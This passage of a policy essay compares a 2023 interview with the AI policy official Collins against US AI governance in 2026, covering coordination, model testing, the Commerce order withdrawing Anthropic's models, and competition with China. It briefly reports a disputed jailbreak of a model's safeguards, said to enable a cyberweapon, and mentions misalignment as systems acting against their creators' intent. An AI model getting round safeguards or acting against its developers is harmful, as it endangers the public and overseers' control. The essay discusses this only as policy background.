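Buchanan and Collins concede as much in their essay, which is a good example of the method. The essay mainly argues that government and industry should cooperate to keep the American lead over China, and it gives catastrophic risk as a "final reason" for that cooperation. They describe misalignment, without using the word, as algorithms "taking actions that their creators do not intend". They then say that if a single user could one day cause a catastrophe, the government would have to consider sweeping regulation "even if that slows innovation". Readers persuaded by the rest of the essay might find that the hardest part to accept.

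Ball would vary the pitch by party. He told Statecraft that Democrats need to hear why a risk matters to each group in their coalition, such as teachers' unions, while Republicans respond to large aims such as keeping humans in control of AI. As a Trump appointee, Ball may not describe both parties evenly, but Collins's advice does omit that officials answer to different supporters.

### Who leads AI policy in 2026

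In June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* named the people then running AI policy: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council. The article mentions neither OSTP nor the NSC, the two White House bodies on Collins's list. Lutnick had just imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic. Bessent did not directly oversee AI testing, but Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic's safety to him. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was in conflict with Bessent and thought the Treasury had become too involved.

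The overlapping responsibilities resemble those Collins described, but one of his reasons for them, that AI was new to government, is weaker now that cabinet members have competed to deal with it. His point that AI is too general for the existing departments still holds. Ball's interview suggests the overlap also arises because Trump prefers to govern through cabinet secretaries he knows well and keeps a smaller White House staff than Biden did. The June reporting is consistent with both explanations.

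For a time, the White House does seem to have had an AI policy coordinator in Susie Wiles, the chief of staff. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months and says she orchestrated the work of the departments and agencies. Axios had written during those months that she was not usually involved in day-to-day AI policy, so she may have settled disputes more than she made policy. On 6 November Trump announced that she would move to a different role, according to Phillips's *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role* (2026). Stephen Miller is her replacement, according to Barmann's *Susie Wiles, First-Ever Female Chief of Staff at the White House* (2026). Wiles had been chief of staff for a little under 22 months, within the range of tenures Collins gave for White House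 staff, and her departure left the White House looking for a new way to coordinate AI policy.

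## What did Collins want government to do, and how have his judgements held up?

When Wiblin asked him in 2023 which approaches to regulating AI were most promising, Collins had no detailed plan, but gave a few measures that he thought nearly everyone could accept. He was also wary of forecasts. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had lost many bets on the pace of technology, and he still had no driving licence after years of telling people he was waiting for self-driving cars. He said AI experts seemed to predict that pace no better than people picked at random.

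### The proposals

Collins wanted more contact between AI laboratories and government, because the two described the same things in different language. He thought this was already improving.

He also wanted officials to consult the public, because AI would affect so much of people's lives that he would worry about even a very competent government of experts deciding alone. He favoured citizens' assemblies, in which a roughly representative group of people hears evidence and discusses what to do. He argued that most people can judge which future they would prefer if someone describes the options well, and mainly need help to see which policies lead there. This was his reply to the usual objection that AI policy is too technical for people chosen at random. He admitted that values and predictions are "almost hopelessly intertwined" in practice, but thought a well-run discussion was a good way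 to separate them.

Collins thought companies had too little reason to pay for safety and ethics research that benefits everyone, so he wanted the government to fund all of it, from work on extinction risk to work on biased algorithms. He hoped a larger budget would also ease the quarrel between the people who worry about each problem, and suggested that a citizens' assembly could help divide the money. Congress has since provided some funding of this kind. According to *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026), Congress approved $55 million in January 2026 for NIST's AI research and measurement. It also approved up to $10 million to expand NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, still considered the centre underfunded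 compared with similar institutes abroad.

Collins was most confident about standards, which he called "as close to a no-brainer as you can get". People can drive a car or take a medicine without understanding it, because someone has tested it against a standard. People choosing an AI system had almost no such assurance. He cited NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework as a start. He imagined a compliance officer at a mid-sized company who searches for advice and finds a thousand papers on AI ethics, some about users' responsibilities and some about the paperclip maximizer thought experiment. The framework gave that person one list to work through. He didn't mind whether the government or an independent body set the standard, or whether binding rules came first, as long as the industry did not capture the process.

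The US government now tests far more models than it did then, but mostly not for that compliance officer's use. Under an executive order of June 2026, officials use a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Because the process is classified, a small company can't see the test results and so can't rely on them. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that in October the administration had still not published the framework that accompanies the order.

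Collins also co-wrote a paper, listed by GovAI, on using privacy-enhancing technologies to govern AI. In the interview he suggested that such tools could let an inspector assess a model's capabilities, or the size of a training run, without collecting other sensitive information. Suppose a law required extra tests for any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A company could run an agreed calculation on encrypted records, and the inspector would learn only whether the total exceeded the limit. But encryption alone can't show that the records are complete, so the inspector would need another way to check that. Collins also noted that these methods have usually required a lot of extra computation.

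### Openness and security

Collins did not settle the hardest question, which was how much openness and competition to give up for security. He admired AI researchers' habit of publishing results and sharing code, but this habit also makes powerful tools easy to copy. He had recently run the largest version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, on his own laptop. He thought that people who were very worried about extinction would want a few developers working closely with the government, and that people who were less worried would want small companies and independent scientists to have access to the best models.

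He compared this to the American argument over guns. Hardly any Americans want to legalise hydrogen bombs or ban kitchen knives, so they argue about where between those extremes to draw the line. But there are plenty of figures on gun deaths and none on AI catastrophes. Wiblin told him about a study in which forecasters and experts had discussed extinction risk at length without coming closer to agreement. Collins hoped that agreed safety benchmarks would help.

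Collins warned against letting the risk from AI override everything else. Many people in history have believed they were inventing the most important thing ever, and he thought the world would be worse if society had set its other values aside each time. This is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

### Emergency powers

Wiblin asked who in government could lock down a laboratory's software if a disaster convinced everyone that the software was dangerous. Collins, who had not worked on this, was "relatively optimistic" that someone could act. But he expected confusion at first about which powers to use, because the existing ones were not designed for AI. Depending on the incident, the job might fall to anyone from the local fire department to the FBI.

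Collins doubted that the Defense Production Act would help much. Trump had used it during the pandemic to get companies to make ventilators, but Collins recalled reading that it probably could not force AI companies to do particular research or to stop doing it. Biden soon used the Act for a narrower purpose in his October 2023 order, where, according to Goldman, it was the basis for requiring companies to report safety tests. This doesn't contradict Collins, because requiring reports is a much weaker power than controlling a company's research.

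The closest thing to a test of his answer came on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

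The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that Amazon had reportedly found. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had exposed only a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and were also present in other public models.

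Commerce did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thought it was most likely the export control regulations, which let the department send a company a letter requiring it to get a licence, without first consulting the public. Commerce had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

How well the law fits depends on what Commerce treats as the export. It could be the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign staff. The export could also be dangerous answers, since the regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled goods, and a model's instructions for a cyberattack arguably qualify. But the order seems to have covered any use of the model, and export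 law has not traditionally treated remote use of American software as an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law covered it.

After two weeks, Commerce let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the administration's approach as volatile.

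Collins's judgement has held up well. The government did find a power in a law written for other purposes, and that law was not the Defense Production Act. But he didn't foresee which law it would be. He discussed export controls only as a way of keeping chips from China, and did not mention Commerce as a body that might step in. It is not public whether officials were confused about their powers, although outside lawyers plainly were unsure. The case was also milder than the one Wiblin described, because there had been no disaster and the two sides disagreed about whether there was a serious danger.

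When Wiblin asked what would change if a laboratory welcomed the government's involvement, Collins agreed that this would make things easier. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a wide release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this cooperation was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The order Trump had signed on 2 June expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress is on the left, but the free-market R Street Institute reached a similar conclusion in *The Fable Fiasco*, which calls the Anthropic letter the compulsory approval system that the order had ruled out.

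Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself called that month for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should write such a system into law. That would remove much of the confusion Collins expected, because officials would know in advance which power to use and what they had to prove.

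### Coordination

Collins was most confident in his judgement that nobody coordinated AI policy. This was a description of the government as he knew it in 2023, not a forecast. He mentioned Sam Altman's proposal for a new AI agency but did not say whether he supported it.

Biden did not create one. His executive order of October 2023 instead required White House national security officials to write a memorandum on AI, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He issued it on 24 October 2024 as National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which set out how national security agencies should adopt AI and manage its risks. It also made the AI Safety Institute the government's main point of contact, according to Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024). *National Security Memorandum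 on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) is addressed to more than a dozen officials, from the vice president to the director of the CIA, which suggests how many people there were to coordinate.

Collins was handling AI at the NSC during this period, but no public source names him as a contributor to the memorandum, and his publisher's biography does not mention it. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* quotes a more senior NSC official, Maher Bitar, who said a few months before the memorandum's release that part of it would remain classified. Officials at Collins's level seldom get public credit for such documents, so he may have worked on it without being named.

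Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, but NSM-25 lasted until 5 June 2026, when he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the new memorandum says the old one burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left them dependent on single vendors. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz saw more continuity than change. Both memoranda, for example, make human commanders answerable for how the military uses AI. Horowitz's view is more useful because a new administration has an obvious reason to exaggerate the difference.

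Testing did change, as Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the National Security Agency, explains in the same article. Under Biden's system, advanced models were tested through NIST, and companies took part voluntarily. NSPM-11 requires the security agencies to build their own means of testing and makes reliability a condition of their contracts. It also forbids companies from disabling or altering an AI system that the military depends on unless they have approval, a rule Nguyen links to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

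The work is still spread across many offices. According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the national cyber director's office, which has a few dozen staff, reportedly led much of the drafting of the 2 June order. OSTP's director has a say in much of that order and, under NSPM-11, helps lead a plan for the computing power that security agencies will need.

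Trump has at least put individuals in charge of AI, first Sacks and then, in October 2026, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026), Clayton took over the White House's AI portfolio, including broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Nobody at the White House had a title like "AI czar" when Collins spoke. But Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies, and a month later the planned departure of Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, still left a gap in coordination.

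### Party politics

Collins said he would love to think that AI would not become a partisan issue, but pointed out that vaccines had. His only reason for hope, which he called "somewhat depressing", was that competition with China was one of the few things both parties agreed on, and they might come to see AI policy as a way to win.

At first events went against him. Trump repealed Biden's AI order, as he had promised in his campaign. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model very good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, and the administration began to change its policy. By early May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, Goldman reported, and had announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said new models should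 be "proven safe — just like an FDA drug".

Goldman noted that the administration justified this by citing immediate threats to national security, while Biden's officials had put more weight on ethics and existential risk. This fits Collins's observation that officials were much easier to interest in misuse than in misalignment. It also suggests that the parties can adopt similar policies without agreeing on their purpose.

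Both parties may want to beat China, but anyone who dislikes a particular rule can argue that it will slow the country down. Trump at first delayed the order on testing because he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Officials had proposed letting the government examine a model for up to 90 days before its release to trusted partners, and the signed version allowed 30. In October the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was still warning against overregulation and calling for closer work with industry to counter China, according to Starks' *National cyber director* (2026).

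By the summer, much of the argument was about whether to trust the people doing the testing. The Center for American Progress accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But it warned in August, using a hypothetical example, that secret rules could let officials give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before the November midterms and refuse it to the Democrats. The midterm results are a poor test of Collins's judgement, since parties win and lose seats for many reasons besides AI.

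In a March 2026 article listed by DFRLab, Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council warned that treating public scepticism about AI as mere noise could cause rapid polarisation. Collins's answer about partisanship was mainly about what politicians wanted, and an agreement between them to beat China would do little for voters who don't trust AI. His proposal for citizens' assemblies addresses that distrust more directly.

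### China

Collins was wary of claims that the United States was far ahead of China in AI. China had published more AI papers for several years, four or five times as many including those in Chinese, and had recently overtaken the United States even among the most cited 1%. He also thought China was clearly better at some kinds of AI, especially computer vision. Counts of papers are a poor guide to who has the best language model, and Collins accepted that Western laboratories led in language models.

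Collins thought they could lose that lead. AI research was unusually open, so rivals could learn from it quickly. Chinese laboratories employed more engineers relative to scientists, and progress had come to depend more on engineering, such as spreading one huge model across many chips. The field might also move on from language models within a couple of years, perhaps to something that suited China better.

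Collins had once expected China's manufacturing skill to close the gap in chips, but he changed his mind when he learned how precise chipmaking machines had to be and how many of their parts came from American allies. China had spent heavily on its own chip industry with middling results. But he argued that export controls mainly raise China's costs, because a laboratory with older chips can use more of them and pay for the extra electricity. When the United States stopped China from buying Intel's Xeon chips for supercomputers, China built a comparable machine with its own chips.

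The American lead has lasted. In August 2026 the Center for American Progress wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had "a clear lead", although it counted the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot among the developers of frontier models. The best downloadable models are Chinese and some months behind the leading American ones. Language models are still the centre of the field. Collins said only that China could catch up and gave no date or probability, so none of this proves him wrong. A lead of a few months is also well short of the "decent number of years" that Wiblin suggested to him.

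His point about copying has held up. Nguyen and Horowitz describe partnerships between the government and AI companies to combat distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers to reproduce its abilities. This works even if the stronger model's makers publish nothing about how they built it.

Collins thought "arms race" only partly described AI competition between the United States and China. The two countries led the field, both were advancing fast, and people in each argued against slowing down in case the other won. But private laboratories did most of the development and coordinated little with each other or with governments, and Western laboratories worried more about each other than about China. American and Chinese researchers were also each other's most frequent foreign collaborators, which he thought might be a basis for cooperation on safety.

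Private companies still build the models, but they are much closer to the government than in 2023. According to the White House, eight leading AI companies agreed in May 2026 to put their systems on the Defense Department's classified networks. The next month, the Commerce Department used export controls to decide who could access Anthropic's models. The American side of the rivalry now looks more like an arms race than it did when Collins described it.
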